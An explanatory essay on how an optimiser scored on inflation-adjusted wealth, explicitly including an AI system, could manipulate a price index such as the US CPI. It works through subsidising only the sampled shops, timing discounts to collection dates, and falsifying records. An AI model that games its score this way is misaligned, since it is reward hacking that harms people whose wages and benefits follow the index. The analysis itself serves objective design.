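# How an optimiser scored on inflation-adjusted wealth could manipulate the price index

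## Wealth in real terms and how a price index is made

A price index is a number that summarises how the prices of many goods have changed since a base date. Economists adjust an amount of money for inflation by dividing it by a price index, and they call the result an amount "in real terms". An index used this way is called a deflator, so real wealth is money wealth divided by the deflator. The US government also uses its consumer price index to adjust tax brackets and benefits, and many employers and landlords use it to adjust wages and rents.

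Someone who wants an agent to make them richer could use the same division to define the agent's objective. The agent might be a fund manager on a bonus or an AI system given a number to raise. Both are optimisers, meaning they search for the actions that raise their score most. The score depends on two numbers, the amount of money and the price index, and a capable optimiser may be able to change both, even though real wealth looks like a more careful choice of score than plain money.

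### The score

Write W for money wealth, P for the price index (set to 1 at the base date) and S for the score:

S = W / P

If W grows at a rate w over a year and P at a rate p, S grows by (1 + w)/(1 + p) − 1, which is close to w − p for small changes. For example, Jared Bernstein reports in *October Inflation Comes in Warm* (econjared, 2026) that the real hourly earnings of US private-sector workers were 0.8 percent lower than a year before, with prices up by about 4 percent. Pay in dollars must therefore have risen by a little over 3 percent.

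An optimiser can double its score S either by doubling its wealth W with the price index P fixed or by halving P with W fixed. A given percentage fall in P is worth more to a richer optimiser. The same 1 percent fall is worth about $10 million to a holder of $1 billion and about $10 billion to a holder of $1 trillion.

The score is adjusted for inflation because a score in plain money has a worse flaw. Inflation tends to raise the dollar price of land, shares and anything else the optimiser owns. An optimiser scored on dollars could therefore do well by buying such assets and waiting, and if it had any influence over a central bank, it would have a reason to push for more inflation. It could score very well even if nobody, including its owner, could buy more than before. Dividing by P prevents this. One test for an index formula in the IMF's *Introduction*, a draft opening chapter for the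 standard manual of index theory, is that the index should double when all current prices double. W and P then rise together and S doesn't change, apart from whatever the optimiser gains at the expense of people who lent it money at a fixed rate.

The quotient S is best read as a quantity, roughly the number of baskets of goods that the money could buy. This follows from the product test, described by Diewert and Shimizu (2025) in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, which requires the change in the value of a set of purchases to equal a price index multiplied by a quantity index. Once someone has picked the price index, dividing the change in value by it gives the quantity index. Diewert and Shimizu also report Eichhorn's 1978 proof that, with two or more goods, no function of prices alone can be multiplied by a function of quantities alone to give total spending in every case.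 For this reason, index theory mostly deals in ratios between two dates and not in "the price level" at one date. A designer who writes "divide by the price level" still has to specify a base date, a list of goods and a formula to make the objective definite.

### From the shop to the index

The US consumer price index is a convenient example because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces it, documents nearly every step. *Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes*, by Matsumoto and Stockburger of the BLS (2025), describes the steps in order, starting with deciding what the index is for. The BLS aims for a cost-of-living index, which measures the change in the spending a household needs to keep the same standard of living. The index covers what urban households buy for their own consumption. It leaves out investments, business purchases and free goods, as well as the rural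 population (about 7 percent of the total), the armed forces, and residents of prisons and nursing homes.

The goods on the list make up the basket, and each has a weight, which is its share of total spending. The BLS takes the weights from a survey of household spending and updates them every year with a lag, so the 2024 index used spending from 2022. Households that spend more count for more in the weights. In BLS's *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026), shelter has a weight of 35.2 percent, food 13.4 percent and energy 7.6 percent. A good's weight determines how much a change in its price moves the index. Gasoline has a weight of 4.1 percent, so halving its price and changing nothing else would lower the index by about 2 percent. Cutting the price of eggs to zero would lower it by about 0.1 percent.

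The largest single item, at 25.9 percent, is owners' equivalent rent, the amount that homeowners would have to pay to rent their own homes. Nobody actually pays this amount, so the BLS estimates it from the rents that tenants pay.

The BLS can't price everything, so it next chooses a sample. According to its *CPI News Release Technical Note*, prices come from 75 urban areas, about 22,000 shops and other establishments, and about 6,000 housing units. Those housing units supply the data for actual rents and owners' equivalent rent, which together make up a third of the index. For other goods, shops with higher sales are more likely to be selected. In each shop, a data collector picks the product to follow, ideally with odds that match the shop's sales figures, or with equal odds if the shop won't share them. The BLS replaces part of the sample every six months, so the whole sample is replaced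 over four years (six for rents).

In 2025 the BLS ran short of resources, stopped collecting prices in three cities and suspended about 15 percent of the sample elsewhere. BLS's *More information on CPI collection reductions* (2025) reports a simulation of losing the three cities over 77 earlier months. The national inflation rate changed by less than a hundredth of a percentage point on average. At published precision, it stayed the same in 52 months, was a tenth of a point higher in 14 and was a tenth lower in 11. This is decent evidence that the index can lose prices from a few places without much harm, but the simulation didn't test the effect of prices chosen to move the index.

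As of 2023, the BLS collected about 94,000 prices a month for goods and services, around two-thirds of them through visits in person, according to the data sources page of its *Consumer Price Index* handbook. The BLS does not release the sampled prices, and will neither confirm nor deny that a given shop or brand is in the sample. Cooperation is voluntary, and non-response is a problem. Matsumoto and Stockburger put the response rate at 81.5 percent in 2013 and 71.5 percent in 2023. When a price is missing, the BLS normally estimates it from the average price change of similar items.

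The BLS needs many rules to decide what price to record. According to the calculation page of its *Consumer Price Index* handbook, a coupon fixed to the shelf lowers the recorded price, but a coupon the shopper brings from home does not. A loyalty-card discount counts only if shoppers can join for free that day. A price of zero would break the formula, so the BLS enters a very small price instead. Analysts review unusual changes and put bounds on extreme ones; the handbook's examples are a tenfold rise and a fall to one-tenth. These rules are sensible, but under each of them the recorded price can differ from the price people pay.

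Products also change between visits. If a carton of orange juice shrinks from 64 ounces to 59 but its price stays the same, the analyst can compare prices per ounce and find a rise of about 8 percent. Most changes are harder to measure. A quality adjustment treats part of a price change as payment for a better or worse product. Suppose a shop replaces a $500 television with a $550 model, and the analyst values the new features at $40. The analyst then compares $540 with $550, a rise of under 2 percent instead of 10. The $40 may come from the manufacturer's costs or from a hedonic regression, a statistical estimate of what buyers pay for each feature. If the two models are essentially the same, the analyst compares their prices directly. If no estimate is possible, the BLS leaves the pair out and imputes the price change from other products.

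### Combining the prices

The BLS combines its prices in two stages. It first averages the price changes within each of 7,776 cells, mostly with a geometric mean. A cell is one type of item in one area, such as electricity in Philadelphia. The BLS then averages the cells, using the spending weights.

A price index can be calculated with any of several formulas. Let p₀ and q₀ be a good's price and quantity at the base date, and p₁ and q₁ its price and quantity now. Σ means a sum over all goods, ∏ means a product over them, and s̄ is a good's share of spending, averaged over the two dates. Suppose a household buys only bread and fuel. At the base date it buys 50 loaves at $2 each and 20 gallons of fuel at $5 a gallon. Now bread costs $3 a loaf and fuel $2.50 a gallon, and the household buys 40 loaves and 40 gallons. The last column shows the score of an optimiser that held $1,000 throughout.

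| Index | Formula | Value | Score on $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laspeyres | Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀ | 200/200 = 1.000 | 1,000 |
| Paasche | Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁ | 220/280 = 0.786 | 1,273 |
| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | 0.886 | 1,128 |
| Törnqvist | ∏(p₁/p₀)^s̄ | 0.888 | 1,126 |

The Laspeyres index, which compares the cost of the old shopping list at both dates, shows no inflation. The Paasche index, which uses the new list, shows that prices fell by about a fifth. The money and the shops are the same in both calculations, but the optimiser's real wealth is unchanged under the Laspeyres index and 27 percent higher under the Paasche index.

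The usual argument for averaging the two is that there is no reason to prefer either list. Diewert and Shimizu explain why the average should be geometric. If the two dates are swapped, the geometric average, known as the Fisher index, becomes its reciprocal, as a sensible measure of change should, but the arithmetic average does not. Averaging also has an economic justification: people buy more of what has become cheaper, and an index with weights from only one date misses this. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025), in *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, call the resulting error substitution bias. The Fisher and Törnqvist indexes use weights from both dates and approximate a true cost-of-living index much better.

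They also need up-to-date quantities, which arrive late. The headline US index therefore prices a basket from an earlier year at current prices. Between yearly updates it is a fixed-basket index, closely related to the Laspeyres. The BLS also publishes a chained index, which multiplies together short comparisons with updated weights. This index is subject to chain drift, the failure to return to its starting value when all prices return to theirs. Matsumoto and Stockburger report that inflation in the headline index has run about 0.25 percentage points a year above inflation in the chained one. Over twenty years that gap would add up to about 5 percent of the score, even without manipulation.

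### Publication

The BLS keeps the figures encrypted until release, and the law bars staff who have seen them from making certain financial trades. Once the headline index is published, the BLS does not revise it, even if better price data turn up.

The federal shutdown of autumn 2025 disrupted this process. The BLS could not send anyone out to collect prices in October, so its systems carried old prices forward, as they do when no other method is available. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that most survey prices came from September and the rents from April, and says that this method can understate inflation when prices are rising. The effect on rents was not due to disappear until April 2026. CBS News' *Inflation remained elevated in October, CPI report shows* (2026) reported that the Labor Department gave no annual inflation rate for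 October 2026 because it had no October 2025 figure for comparison. The official index was probably a bit low for some months, even though everyone involved had followed the published rules.

### Three ways to lower the index

It helps to separate the published index P from what prices have really done, which can be written P*. Nobody observes P* directly, and economists do not fully agree on how to define it, but the distinction is clear enough to split the score in two:

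S = W/P = (W/P*) × (P*/P)

The designer wanted to increase W/P*, the amount of goods that the money will actually buy. The other factor, P*/P, is the ratio of the actual price level to the recorded index. An optimiser can raise S by raising either factor.

The optimiser can make goods cheaper for everyone. If it finds a way to produce fuel at half the cost and the saving reaches buyers, P* falls and P follows. The owner can buy more, and so can everybody else. A designer might count this as an advantage of the deflator, since it gives the optimiser some reason to lower other people's cost of living. But prices also fall when households lose their incomes and sellers grow desperate. Because the formula includes prices but not what people have to spend, an optimiser holding cash would score well in a depression.

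An optimiser that knew or guessed which products and homes were in the sample could subsidise only those. Every recorded price would be one that a shop really charged, but the sample would no longer represent the goods outside it, so P would drop while P* hardly moved. This differs only in degree from making goods cheaper for everyone. A subsidy on all gasoline does help drivers, while a subsidy on one brand at one set of pumps helps almost nobody.

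The optimiser can also falsify the record, by altering the data or by controlling the people who publish the figure. P then falls without anyone paying less. *The Billion Prices Project* (Cavallo and Rigobon, 2016) reports that Argentina's government did this between 2007 and 2015. Falsification also harms other people, because wages, benefits and tax brackets tied to the index fall behind actual prices. Subsidising the sample on a large enough scale would harm them in the same way.

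Making the recorded goods cheaper and falsifying the record are both forms of reward hacking, which is raising a measured score in a way its designer did not intend. The score goes up while the thing it was supposed to represent stays the same or gets worse.

The term comes from work on AI, where NIST, the US standards agency, uses it for models that settle on unintended solutions with a high reward. It fits a human optimiser equally well. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) recounts a formal definition, under which a proxy for the true objective is hackable if it ranks some course of action above a truly better one. Measured real wealth is hackable in this sense. Suppose the owner can either do nothing or spend 1 percent of the fortune on bribes that lower the published index by 3 percent. The bribes raise S by about 2 percent, but the owner can then buy 1 percent less than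 before.

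## Choosing the goods in which wealth is counted

A designer who chooses the goods in the deflator also partly chooses what the optimiser will do, even if every price is recorded accurately. This depends on the optimiser being able to move prices, whereas most people who use a price index can safely assume that they can't move prices themselves.

### Why the basket changes the objective

Suppose bread costs $2 a loaf and fuel costs $5 a gallon, and a small investor is choosing between a plan that ends with $1,000 and one that ends with $900. The $1,000 buys more bread, more fuel and more of any mixture of the two. The investor's score is a different number in loaves than in gallons, but the $1,000 plan scores higher in both.

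Suppose an optimiser owns the fuel supply. Under plan A it keeps the price at $5 and ends with $1,000. Under plan B it cuts the price to $3 and ends with $900.

| Plan | Money | Price of fuel | Wealth in loaves | Wealth in gallons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1,000 | $5 | 500 | 200 |
| B | $900 | $3 | 450 | 300 |

An optimiser scored in bread picks plan A, and one scored in fuel picks plan B. If an optimiser is scored in baskets of 15 loaves and 2 gallons of fuel, either plan buys 25 baskets. It picks plan B if the basket has more fuel per loaf than this, and plan A if it has less.

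A firm with market power acts differently depending on the goods in which its profit is counted, which economists call the price normalisation problem. Normalising prices means setting the price of some good or basket, the numéraire, to 1 and measuring everything else against it. *Cournot-Nash Competition in a General Equilibrium Model of International Trade* (Dierker, Dierker and Grodal, 2003) explains the problem with budget lines. Each plan the firm could choose has a line showing the combinations of goods its shareholders could buy with the profits. If the firm can't affect prices, the lines are parallel, and the plan with the outermost line is best whichever basket is used. If the firm's plan changes relative prices, the lines can cross, and then which plan is better depends on the basket.

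There is a short algebraic version in Willenbockel (2004), in *The Price Normalisation Problem in General Equilibrium Models with Oligopoly Power*. Let q be the firm's output, r(q) the price of its product in units of some other good, and π₁ and π₂ its profit counted in its own product and in the other good. Then

π₂(q) = r(q) × π₁(q)

and so, differentiating,

π₂′ = r × π₁′ + r′ × π₁.

At the output that maximises π₁, the first term is zero. The second term is negative as long as the firm makes a profit, because producing more lowers the price. A firm that counts in the other good will therefore want to produce less and charge more. The two objectives lead to the same output only if the firm has no effect on the price or makes no profit.

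Willenbockel cites examples by Böhm (1994) and Grodal (1996) in which nearly every physically possible production plan is an equilibrium under some choice of numéraire. Dierker and Grodal (1998) write in *Modelling Policy Issues in a World of Imperfect Competition* that the concept of profit "loses its meaning" once firms influence prices strategically.

### One firm under four deflators

Dierker and colleagues give a small numerical example. Two identical countries each have one unit of capital and one of labour, which they use to make two goods, x and y. Many competing producers make y, but a single large firm in each country makes x. Consumers treat the two goods symmetrically. The firm chooses its output to maximise its profit, measured in units of a basket with a share β of x and 1 − β of y. Dividing profit by the price of this basket is the same as dividing it by a fixed-basket index.

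The table shows what happens when the countries don't trade. The price of x is in units of y. The output in the last row follows from the symmetry of the example and is not in the paper.

| Weight of x in the deflator (β) | Output of x | Price of x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.19 | 2.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

Every row has the same technology, consumers and monopoly. At β = 0 the firm charges more than twice the competitive price, and at β = 1 it charges the competitive price and has no market power.

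The firm's mark-up rule explains the pattern. Let p be the price of x, p′ the (negative) change in that price per extra unit of output, and c the cost of an extra unit, all in units of y. The firm produces up to the point where

c = p + p′x × (1 − β)/(βp + 1 − β).

When β = 0, the fraction is 1 and this is the textbook monopoly rule. As β rises, the fraction shrinks, reaching 0 at β = 1, where price equals cost. This happens because a firm that holds back output to raise its price also raises its own deflator. If the deflator contains only x, the price of x in units of the deflator is always 1, so the firm cannot raise it by holding back output.

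Market power disappears completely only because the model assumes, as is common in trade theory, that the firm ignores its own effect on wages and the cost of capital. Dierker and colleagues also treat a firm that foresees those effects. More weight on x still makes it produce more, but their formula leaves some of the mark-up in place even at β = 1. So the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but the complete disappearance of market power is partly an artefact of the assumption.

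Counting profit entirely in y is a mistake even for selfish shareholders. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 lowers profit measured in y, but the shareholders are better off because they also buy x, which is now cheaper, and everyone else gains too. Trade economists have nonetheless usually counted profit in the competitive good. Dierker and colleagues ask why a baker should measure profit in butter when the shareholders eat both bread and butter.

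The choice of deflator can matter more than large changes in policy. With β = 0, opening the border makes the two firms compete and lowers the price from 2.12 to 1.44. Changing β to 0.5 with the border closed lowers it to 1.36. In a variant where the countries have somewhat different amounts of capital and labour, the same change of basket makes a country that had exported x import it instead. In another variant, with economies of scale, a firm that is profitable at β = 0 would make a loss at β = 0.5, so it stays out of the market. But if two countries differ only in size and there are no economies of scale, the smaller one still exports x for every basket except the extreme β = 1.

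The weights in the deflator act like penalties for overcharging. An optimiser scored on dollars divided by the consumer price index incurs a small penalty for overcharging on anything in the index and no direct penalty for overcharging on things outside it, such as business equipment. A designer who picked the index only because it was the official one has probably not thought about this.

### How large the optimiser has to be

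Willenbockel doubts that this matters much in practice. He models an economy with one monopolised good and one competitive good, and compares two versions of the monopolist. The first uses the textbook mark-up and ignores its effect on wages and other people's incomes. The second takes everything into account and maximises what its shareholders can buy. The table shows how far the first version's choices are from the second's.

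| Monopolist's share of consumer spending | Price | Output | Consumers' welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | +1.5% | −3.2% | 0.0% |
| 8% | +4.2% | −8.0% | −0.1% |
| 18% | +9.1% | −14.6% | −1.5% |
| 33% | +17.3% | −23.4% | −4.4% |
| 51% | +29.8% | −31.5% | −10.1% |
| 95% | +138.4% | −45.7% | −38.1% |

This gives a sense of scale, though it measures the loss from ignoring the problem rather than the gap between the two worst baskets, which could be larger. Willenbockel finds the same pattern when several firms share the market, and concludes that the issue is negligible for models of normal, diversified economies.

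He is probably right about existing companies. Azar and Vives (2021), in *General Equilibrium Oligopoly and Ownership Structure*, point out that General Motors and Walmart have never employed more than 1 percent of the US workforce. They also note that the five largest technology companies made up nearly 15 percent of US stock market value in 2019, but that is the combined share of five companies, and it measures market value rather than consumer spending.

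The thresholds may be lower for an optimiser scored on real wealth, because these models deflate a single period's profit, whereas the score W/P deflates an entire fortune. A richer optimiser therefore has a stronger incentive to keep the index low, even if its sales are no larger. If an optimiser worth $1 trillion sells a good with a weight of 1 percent in the index, raising the price of that good by 1 percent lowers its score by about $100 million.

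### Letting the owners' purchases set the basket

If the choice of basket is arbitrary, an obvious remedy is to measure wealth in the goods that the owners buy. In *The price normalization problem in imperfect competition*, Dierker and Grodal (1999) propose that a firm should maximise wealth measured this way, which they call shareholders' real wealth.

The firm's current plan fails the test if some other plan would let the shareholders afford the bundle of goods they buy under the current one and have money left over. A plan that passes against every alternative maximises real wealth. In *Objectives of an Imperfectly Competitive Firm*, Dierker, Dierker and Grodal (2000) stress that the test requires little information, since the firm needs to know what its shareholders buy as a group but not how much satisfaction they get from it.

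In the numerical example, the mark-up rule becomes

c = p + p′ × (x − xₛ)

where xₛ is the amount of x that the shareholders themselves buy. The firm ignores its effect on the price they pay for that part and uses its market power on the rest. Dierker and colleagues put it bluntly: shareholders want their firm "to exploit all other consumers but not themselves". The price comes out at about 1.82, so counting profit in y had made it about 16 percent too high from the shareholders' own point of view. The good takes a little over a third of spending at that point, for which Willenbockel's table gives 17 percent. The models differ in several ways, so the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the size estimates are not peculiar to one model.

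The remedy doesn't always pick out one plan. Suppose the owner of the fuel supply would buy 400 loaves and 40 gallons under plan A, and 300 loaves and 100 gallons under plan B. The first bundle would cost $920 under plan B, which is more than the $900 available. The second would cost $1,100 under plan A, which is more than the $1,000 available. Both plans pass the test, and only the owner's preferences could settle which is better. Sometimes no plan passes, because the comparisons can run in a circle. Dierker and colleagues show that a concave profit function is enough to rule this out. They also construct a case in which several plans pass, but for each of them, another plan combined with some way of sharing out the goods would make every shareholder better off.

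*Imperfect Competition and the Firm* (Keiding and Tvede, 1999) raises a different worry. Under its assumptions, firms that maximise real wealth reach an outcome that perfect competition could also have produced after some redistribution of income. Keiding and Tvede take this as a sign that the objective is still flawed, since one would expect large firms to behave differently from small ones. In the simpler version of their argument, which uses a weaker objective, they assume that a firm can achieve through the market any improvement it could make by handing goods directly to its shareholders. The firm in the numerical example presumably doesn't meet this condition, because it can only vary its output and it keeps its price 82 percent above the competitive level. A very capable optimiser, with many ways to influence a market, might come closer to meeting it.

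Azar and Vives base each firm's objective on its shareholders' utilities instead of their purchases. The firm maximises a weighted average of those utilities, with weights that reflect how much control each shareholder has. Utility depends on what a person's money will buy, so doubling all prices and incomes leaves it unchanged, and the choice of numéraire does not affect the firm's objective.

In their simplest model there is one consumer good, and each owner holds part of their wealth in one firm and spreads the rest over all the firms. A firm then maximises its own profit plus a fraction λ of every other firm's profit, all in units of the consumer good. With J firms, and a share φ of each owner's portfolio spread over the whole market,

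λ = (2 − φ)φ / [(1 − φ)²J + (2 − φ)φ].

If there are ten firms and each owner spreads half of their portfolio across them, λ is about 0.23, so a firm counts a dollar of a rival's profit as 23 cents of its own. If the owners spread everything, λ is 1 and the firms act like a single firm. In this model, more diversification lowers employment and real wages. A manager trying to serve the same owners would behave differently simply because those owners had rearranged their portfolios.

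This approach is also partly arbitrary, because a weighted average of utilities depends on the scale used for each person. Doubling one shareholder's scale would shift the firm towards that shareholder's wishes. Azar and Vives acknowledge this and refer to a possible justification, in which managers who compete for shareholders' votes end up maximising such an average.

Both remedies remove the numéraire, but they require choosing whose consumption counts. In Azar and Vives's model, workers buy the same good as the owners, but no firm's objective includes the workers' consumption. At the opposite extreme, Willenbockel considers a monopoly that everyone owns equally. It serves its owners best by charging the competitive price and making no profit, because any profit they received would come from their own purchases. A firm that maximises its owners' real wealth may therefore charge a high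 mark-up or none, depending on who the owners are.

### Rich and poor households

The official index weights urban households in proportion to their spending. In 2021, the poorest fifth of these households, ranked by income adjusted for household size, accounted for about 11 percent of the weight and the richest fifth for about 33 percent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes separate research price indexes for five income groups, but warns that they may have larger errors than the official index. From 2006 to 2023, prices rose by 2.66 percent a year for the poorest fifth of households and 2.38 percent for the richest fifth. After those 18 years, the same fortune would give an optimiser a score about 5 percent higher if it were adjusted with the richest fifth's index instead of the poorest fifth's.

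The inflation gap between rich and poor households sometimes changes sign. Chakrabarti, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Heterogeneity Indicators*, found that in April 2026 inflation was above average for low- and middle-income households and below average for high-income households, because petrol had become expensive and rich households spend a smaller share of their budgets on it. Most groups were within about 0.4 percentage points of the national average. Rural households, which the official index leaves out, had inflation 0.79 points above it.

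These figures probably understate the differences. The statisticians apply different weights to the same recorded prices, so they miss any tendency for rich and poor households to use different shops or buy different brands within a category.

The choice of goods changes only the reported return for a passive investor, but for an optimiser that can move prices, it also changes which prices are worth moving. In 2021, groceries made up 11.1 percent of the index for the poorest fifth of households and 7.1 percent for the richest fifth. A 10 percent fall in grocery prices would therefore lower the index by about 1.1 percent for the poorest fifth and 0.7 percent for the richest. A designer who wanted the optimiser to give higher priority to cheap food could use the poorest households' weights, which may be a good idea but means deciding whom the optimiser should benefit.

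### Rawls's index of primary goods

Political philosophers have faced the same problem. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that a society should arrange its inequalities so that the worst-off group does as well as possible. He proposed to identify that group by counting "primary goods", things that people want whatever else they want, such as liberties, positions of authority, income and wealth. In *The Indexing Problem Part One*, Wolff (2013) explains that this requires an index, because people must choose between arrangements that offer more of one good and less of another, and so need a single number to compare. Wolff thinks Rawls's treatment of the problem was arbitrary.

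In *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, Fleurbaey (2006) describes how Rawls tried to narrow the problem. Basic liberties come first and everyone has them equally, so nobody needs to weigh them against money. Better-off people usually have more of every remaining good, so they rank higher under any weights. Weights are then needed only for the worst-off group, and Rawls suggested asking which combination of goods a representative member of that group would rationally prefer. He admitted that this relied on intuition.

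The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that with more than one primary good, choosing the weights is in principle as hard as comparing different people's well-being, which Rawls had hoped to avoid. Richard Arneson later turned the objection into a dilemma. If everyone's goods get the same weights, people with unusual tastes can complain that the index measures their lives by someone else's idea of a good life. If the weights come from each person's own preferences, the index starts to measure satisfaction, which defeats the purpose of counting goods.

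Fleurbaey gives the dilemma a precise form. He considers an index that compares any person holding any bundle of goods with any other person holding any other bundle, and asks for three properties:

- If a person prefers one bundle to another, the index ranks that person higher with the preferred bundle.
- The comparison depends only on the satisfaction that people get from the bundles they hold, and not on how they would feel about other bundles.
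- The comparison uses only each person's order of preference, and not any number for how satisfied they are.

He proves that no index has all three. Using the same weights for everyone gives up respect for individual preferences, and comparing satisfaction directly requires numbers for satisfaction. To get around this result, Fleurbaey favours what he calls the fairness approach, which uses people's preferences over bundles they don't hold. A cost-of-living index for a single household is similar in spirit. It measures how much money the household would need, at reference prices that someone still has to choose, to be as well off as it is now.

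The rule that a person with more of everything is better off can conflict with what people want, even though it ranks only the clear cases. Amartya Sen defended a version of this rule, and it matches the case where one budget line lies entirely outside another. Suppose Ann cares mostly about bread and Bob mostly about fuel. At first Ann has 2 loaves and 6 gallons, and Bob has 1 loaf and 5 gallons, so Ann counts as better off. Then Ann gets 5 loaves and 1 gallon instead, and Bob gets 6 loaves and 2 gallons. Ann likes the change and Bob doesn't, but the rule now puts Bob ahead because he has more of both goods.

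Gibbard's *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1979) replaces the index with a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options uncompared. That is a legitimate answer for a theory of justice, but an optimiser needs some way to choose between the uncompared options, and supplying the missing comparisons means choosing weights for the goods.

### Whether real wealth is a neutral goal

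Someone might defend real wealth as a neutral objective because money can buy whatever its owner turns out to want, and the deflator only removes inflation. On this view, the objective doesn't favour particular goods, such as bread or fuel, or anybody's way of life.

The best support for this view is that it is almost exactly true of small agents. If an investor can't affect prices and future prices are known, every basket ranks the investor's plans in the same order. When future prices are uncertain, an investor scored in fuel may place different bets from one scored in bread. Willenbockel's figures support the view for quite large firms too. A designer writing an objective for an ordinary fund manager can reasonably pick a broad official index and not worry about this particular problem.

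The defence depends on the optimiser staying small, but the objective rewards it for growing. A successful optimiser will tend to acquire market power, and then the weights that had only scaled its score begin to affect its decisions. If its fortune is large enough, this can happen well before it dominates consumer spending. The designer may have chosen those weights years earlier, when they made no practical difference.

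A defender could fall back on the owner's own basket, which is a better-founded choice than an arbitrary good or a national average. The objective is then fairly well defined for a single owner whose purchases are known and stable, apart from ties like the one between plans A and B. It works less well for an owner who will spend most of the money on companies or land, which no consumer basket covers, or for a group of owners who disagree. Even where it works, it gives the optimiser no reason to spare other people from high prices, except on goods the owner also buys.

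An ordinary company's objective is partisan too, so this defect isn't unique to real wealth. But it does mean that the choice of deflator isn't purely technical. Rawls eventually said much the same about his own index. In a 1982 passage that Fleurbaey quotes, he called the task "a moral and practical problem", not a search for an accurate measure of some attribute known to science.

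## Paying to lower the prices the index records

An optimiser can lower the index without falsifying anything if it pays part of the shoppers' bills. Governments have done this when wages were tied to a price index. Simple algebra shows how rich a private optimiser would need to be to gain from doing the same.

### When a subsidy pays

Let C be yearly consumer spending and w the weight of some good in the index, so that shoppers spend wC a year on it. Suppose the optimiser pays a fraction d of the good's price for T years. This costs wdCT, and the index falls from 1 to 1 − wd. The score goes from W to

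(W − wdCT) / (1 − wd),

which is an improvement whenever

W > CT.

The optimiser gains from subsidising a good if its wealth is larger than consumers' total spending while the discount lasts. The good's weight in the index and the size of the discount don't affect this condition, because each changes the gain and the cost in the same proportion. A good with a small weight, for example, hardly moves the index but is proportionally cheap to subsidise.

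If C is $20 trillion, roughly the US figure, and the discount lasts a month, the threshold is about $1.7 trillion. Suppose an optimiser worth $5 trillion halves the price of goods that make up 10 percent of the index. It pays about $83 billion, the index falls by 5 percent, and its score rises by 3.5 percent. Once prices return to normal, its owner can buy 1.7 percent less than before.

Above the threshold, the optimiser has no reason to stop at one good. If it cut every price to a tenth for the month, it would spend $1.5 trillion and raise its score from $5 trillion to $35 trillion. The statistics agency might reject such prices, but the formula for the score contains no limit.

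The threshold can be much lower for an optimiser that owns the seller. A firm that charges its profit-maximising price loses almost nothing from a small price cut, because the extra sales nearly make up for the lower price.

### Discounting only the sample

If the sampled shops account for a share s of sales, an optimiser that knows which shops they are can offer the discount there and nowhere else. The index falls by wd as before, but the cost is only swdCT, so the move pays when

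W > sCT.

The table gives the threshold for C = $20 trillion.

| Length of the discount | All sales discounted | 1% of sales discounted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A year | $20 trillion | $200 billion |
| A month | $1.7 trillion | $17 billion |
| A day | $55 billion | $550 million |

The true share could be well below 1 percent, since collectors track particular products within each shop. If each of the roughly 94,000 products the BLS prices every month had monthly sales of $10,000 in its shop, those sales would total $940 million. These products exclude rents and make up about two-thirds of the index, so the threshold would be about $1.4 billion. The sales figure is a guess, but it suggests that an optimiser with the full list would not need an extraordinary fortune.

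An optimiser without the list could guess which prices are recorded. If it discounts a share s of sales and those sales supply a share f of the recorded prices, the threshold is (s/f)CT. Because the BLS is more likely to select shops with higher sales, discounting a random 1 percent of sales will lower about 1 percent of the recorded prices on average. The ratio s/f is then about 1, and guessing is no better than discounting everything.

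This protection is weaker in shops that won't share their sales figures, because every product there is equally likely to be selected. If such a shop sells ten brands of coffee and the least popular has 1 percent of coffee sales, that brand still has a one in ten chance of being recorded. Discounting the least popular brand in many such shops would reduce the threshold to about a tenth of CT, as long as few shoppers switched to it. An optimiser that owned the shops could create this opportunity by refusing to share the figures.

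It is also hard to keep the sample of shops secret. Price collectors return to many of the shops in person for years, so the staff may well know that their shop is included. Argentine officials who wanted a lower inflation figure demanded the names of the sampled shops.

### The date of measurement

A discount affects the score only if it is in force when a collector records the price. An optimiser that knows the month in which its score will be read can limit the discount to that month. If it also knows the day of each visit, it can limit the discount to one day, and the threshold falls by another factor of about 30.

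A designer could divide wealth by the average of the index over a year. The optimiser would then have to keep the discount going all year to get the full effect, and the threshold for discounting all sales would rise to $20 trillion. Using the index for one month, chosen at random and announced afterwards, would give the same protection on average, because a one-month discount costs a twelfth as much as a year-long one but has only a one in twelve chance of counting.

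Frequent readings also discourage this manipulation if the reward is the sum of the scores. With ten yearly readings, money spent on a discount at the first reading raises one score but reduces the wealth counted in all ten. The threshold is therefore about ten times as high, or $17 trillion for a month-long discount on all sales. At the last reading it is back to $1.7 trillion, so one would expect this kind of manipulation towards the end of a manager's contract or an AI system's task.

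### Extra sales and old weights

The derivation assumes that shoppers buy the same amounts as before. If sales of the discounted good grow by a fraction g, the optimiser must also subsidise the extra sales, and the threshold rises to (1 + g)CT. If tinned food is half price for a month and people buy a year's supply, the threshold is twelve times as high. Rent and haircuts are safer to subsidise because people can't stock up on them.

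If an optimiser's fortune is 20 percent above CT and each 1 percent off the price raises sales by 2 percent, its best discount is about 5 percent, and at 10 percent it only breaks even. Such an optimiser would do better with small discounts on many goods than with a large discount on one, and small discounts are also harder to notice.

These results are for a fixed-basket index. In an index that uses current quantities, selling more of the discounted good also increases its weight, which makes the index fall further and offsets some of the cost. With some chained indexes, repeated discounts can leave the index lower even after prices recover, an effect called chain drift.

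A fixed basket has a weakness of its own, which is that its weights go out of date. If people now spend a share a of their budgets on a good that has weight w in the index, a subsidy costs adCT and lowers the index by wd. The threshold becomes

W > (a/w)CT,

so the best goods to subsidise are those that have too much weight.

US rents are an example only if the optimiser knows which homes' rents the BLS is about to record. Tenants' rent has a weight of only about 7 percent, but it determines a third of the index once owners' equivalent rent is included. Nobody has to subsidise the owners' part, so a/w is only about 0.22. However, the BLS records each home's rent only once every six months, so a month-long discount for all tenants would affect only about a sixth of the sample, which more than cancels the advantage.

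### Britain's food subsidies

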